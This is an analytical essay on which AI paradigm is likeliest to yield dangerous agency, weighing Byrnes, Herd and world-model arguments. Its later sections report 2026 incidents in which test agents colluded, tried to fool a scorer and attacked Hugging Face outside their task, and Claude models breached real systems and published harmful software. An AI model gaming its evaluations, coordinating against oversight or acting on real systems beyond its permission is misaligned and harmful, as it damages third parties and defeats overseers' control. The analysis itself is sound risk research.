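*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues more broadly that the greatest danger will come from a replacement for language models. Byrnes expects this replacement to be "brain-like", by which he means a still undiscovered form of reinforcement learning that builds a model of the world and plans with it.

His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units and, on his account, starts out nearly random and learns almost everything. One basic brain design has produced farming, science and rockets without being redesigned for each task. So an algorithm exists that can do these things, and the genome is small enough that the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. He thinks language models lack this algorithm and make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

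Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system to human level would need about one gaming graphics card, and that turning an unimpressive version into superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and rules that apply to giant data centres would hardly affect them. There would also be few weaker versions in use to learn from. He considers research on replacing language models the most dangerous kind of AI research, even when researchers say their work makes AI more controllable.

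In an interview with Transformer, Adam Marblestone, an AI researcher with an interest in neuroscience, gives another reason to worry about replacing language models. A language model starts with roughly normal human values because it learned from human writing, while a system that learns only from rewards doesn't start with them. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

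Byrnes's argument from the brain is good evidence that another algorithm exists, but weak evidence about when anyone will find it. By his own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking. He illustrates how long an important idea can remain undiscovered with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, but the comparison can't be used to estimate how long this search will take. He also considers the objection that AI will discover the new paradigm before people do. He expects language models to be no more than a useful research tool in that search, and says that if they did find it, what came next would still be the bigger problem.

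The weakest part of Byrnes's case is his claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or software developers add. He does not defend this claim in the essay. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, summarises Byrnes as expecting language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. Language-model agents caused real harm in 2026, which counts against at least the mild version of this view. That harm does not yet show that such agents could take over from people, which is the danger Byrnes has in mind.

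### Language models with parts added

Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, starts from a different picture of the brain. Herd proposed using a language model as the engine of a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the mind with separate parts for functions such as memory, perception and decision-making. AutoGPT, an early agent program, already had simple versions of several of these parts. It split a goal into subgoals, checked whether it had met them and stored its experiences in files.

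Herd argued that each addition makes the others more useful. For example, a memory of past shopping trips helps an agent more if the agent can also detect which part of the current order is going wrong. Anyone could experiment with these additions without the expense of training a new language model. He concluded that such agents might become dangerous before any other kind of general AI.

Lookahead is part of Herd's argument. A person facing a rickety bridge stops, imagines crossing it, remembers similar bridges, and perhaps looks for more information. Herd thought a language model could not do this on its own, because it had to decide in a single pass. He thought added software could have it predict several outcomes and keep thinking until it was confident enough to choose.

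Herd was more hopeful than Byrnes about safety because agents of this kind do much of their thinking in English, so people can read their plans and write their goals in ordinary language. The philosopher Cameron Buckner explores a related idea in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, where a language model serves as inner speech within a larger system.

Much of this prediction has come true, though not quite as Herd described it. Agents with memory, tools and software to manage their work are now standard. But developers made part of this progress by training the language model itself, and current models can reason for a long time before they act. Herd allowed for this when he warned that larger models might overtake the whole approach. His argument also covers many possible additions to language models, so he could be right about combinations in general even if memory and task management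 supply most of the benefit and a separate world model adds little.

### The premises of the combination view

Applied to world models, the argument needs several premises, including that the parts already exist. This is true for software, where language world models can imitate terminals, websites and online services with some success, but less true for the physical world. Speaking to Transformer, Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

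Another premise is that the parts can share text. A language model can propose an action in words, and a language world model can describe the predicted result in words, so connecting them takes little more than a prompt. Visual world models are harder to connect, because Genie 3 returns moving images and JEPA predicts vectors that people can't read. An agent using either must convert the output into a form the language model can use, and the conversion may lose important details.

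The view also assumes that each part supplies what the other lacks. In Chen and Chen's experiment, forecasts improved an agent's choices only when they came from a model with more knowledge than the agent. A simulator built from a similar language model therefore adds little, at least on tasks the agent's own knowledge already covers. A simulator trained on millions of hours of video might add much more to a language model that has no experience handling physical objects.

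The remaining premise, which people rarely state, is that language-model agents are not yet dangerous because they lack this knowledge. A good simulator could remove an important safeguard if agents fail at long harmful plans because of poor foresight, but better foresight would change less if they fail for other reasons, such as losing track of their instructions.

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a large developer pursuing this approach. At the start of 2025, it announced plans to build large models that simulate the world. That May, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the company was working to extend Gemini, its main language model, into a world model that could make plans and imagine new experiences. Its Gemini-based agent SIMA 2 already practises in worlds generated by Genie 3, but those worlds support little more than simple actions such as walking and jumping.

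Google DeepMind's plan counts as combination if Gemini learns to simulate the world and the finished agent queries those simulations before acting, but as further training if the simulations only serve to make Gemini a better agent. In an interview that Transformer quotes, Hassabis put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that developers might combine a new paradigm with language models, which would make the jump Byrnes expects less sudden. Another comment predicts that general AI will turn out to be a language model with a few additions, and that no wholly different design will be needed. If either is right, people would probably have some chance to study intermediate systems before the most dangerous ones arrived.

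### Agents that have already entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with the research group Redwood Research.

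Mistakes in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, so these agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

The agents' plans also relied on a wrong prediction. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without carrying out those plans. A more accurate model of the scorer might therefore have made them better at cheating and spared Hugging Face.

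Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were taking part in simulated break-ins and were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model realised its target was a real company and carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An early version of another model tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

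Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. During that run, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and it clearly judged only about 1% of the results of its actions to be signs of a real system. When separate copies of the model saw those results one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system.

The researchers then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Stating unambiguously that the system was live stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead. So better information about the consequences was not enough by itself. A separate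 world model might have had the same problem unless it could block the action.

Neither account mentions a separate world model in the agents. Anthropic describes simulated responses only as something its investigators used when replaying the incidents. METR names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model among those involved. Some agents may still have had a simulator, because people investigating an agent's behaviour have little reason to list every component. Outsiders also don't know how much the developers trained these models on next-state prediction or in simulated environments. The incidents therefore fit the further-training route best, but they don't rule out the other two.

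### Whether the incidents count as dangerous agency

LeCun does not think they do. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the developers had designed their sandboxes badly. (A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from real systems.)

He is right about the sandboxes. Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents knew that it was out of scope. In the Claude incidents, the models pursued their assigned task, and Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts to conceal their actions. It attributes the harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

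The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting the definition of danger used here. The agents competently pursued an aim that people did not intend, over several days and with a great deal of cooperation. It is less clear that they would have been hard to stop. Activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended, and the investigators do not know why the runs ended. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

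The Claude incidents are weaker examples. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still far too high to be reassuring, although the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

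### Weighing the routes

The routes differ greatly in how far along they are:

| | Replacement | Combination | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available parts | Early world models and robot demonstrations | Usable simulators for software, weaker ones for the physical world | Capable agents in everyday use |
| Measured gains | Little that allows comparison with language-model agents | Modest for older web agents, unclear for the best current ones | Very large on web tasks since 2024 |
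| Investment | Over $3 billion in four start-ups, some of it for other purposes | No separate figure | Trillions of dollars committed to leading language-model developers |
| Adoption | AMI is not yet seeking revenue | Mostly research systems | Already the standard way to build agents |

The $3 billion is Transformer's total for AMI, World Labs, Odyssey and Ineffable Intelligence. It overstates the investment in replacing language models, since a simulator from World Labs or Odyssey could also serve a language-model agent. Ineffable is betting on reinforcement learning without human data, not specifically on world models. The "trillions" figure comes from ABC News, which reports that investors are committing that much to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

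On this evidence, further training is the most likely source of danger in the near future. It has the most funding and the best-performing agents, and it is the only route with anything resembling a real case of dangerous agency. WebDreamer's gain of 11 points on live websites is small compared with the progress agents have made without a separate simulator.

However, investment and adoption are weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario. If he is right about how little computation a brain-like system needs, a small group could build one without much investment, and it could become dangerous before anyone sold it as a product. Low investment makes replacement look less likely to come first, but it is not evidence of how dangerous a replacement would be.

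Hybrid agents could spread quickly if they started to work well, because a developer can add a simulator to an existing agent without persuading anyone to switch to a new kind of AI. But simulation roughly doubled WebDreamer's time per shopping task, and customers may not accept that delay for a slightly higher success rate. The case for combination is strongest in robotics, where language models have the most to learn and mistakes do the most damage. Even there, combination would probably produce a more capable agent, which is dangerous only if its goals are bad or its instructions allow harm.

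### What would change each side's mind

LeCun's view of language models would be hard to defend if a language model in a robot body, without a separately trained world model, learned to drive or do housework after a few hours of practice. His view of risk would need to change if agents repeatedly escaped from well-designed sandboxes or deliberately caused harm that served no assigned task. The most persuasive evidence for his critics would be an AMI system that planned over long periods and reliably obeyed its built-in cost functions, even when researchers gave it strong incentives to find loopholes.

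Byrnes says that no current AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If a language model did this with only further training and ordinary software, he would have to give up his claim that such models are the wrong kind of algorithm. People who dismiss his scenario should reconsider if a small team trained a general learner from scratch on cheap hardware and it quickly mastered many unrelated skills.

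Supporters of combination need a test that is still missing for web agents, comparing one of the best 2026 models with and without a separate world model. It should use long tasks and give both versions equal computing time. If the world model added nothing even on unfamiliar or physical tasks, there would be little reason to expect danger from this route in particular. If it added a lot, those who expect further training to be enough should change their minds, especially if the agent also became better at carrying out harmful plans in a safe test environment.

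The case that further training is the main danger would also weaken if harmful actions became rare in realistic tests while newer models grew more capable, because the value of $d$ for this route would fall. Fuller descriptions of the agents in the 2026 incidents could weaken it too. The incidents are the strongest evidence of danger from further training, but if the agents had been consulting a separate simulator, the incidents would instead be evidence of danger from combining paradigms.
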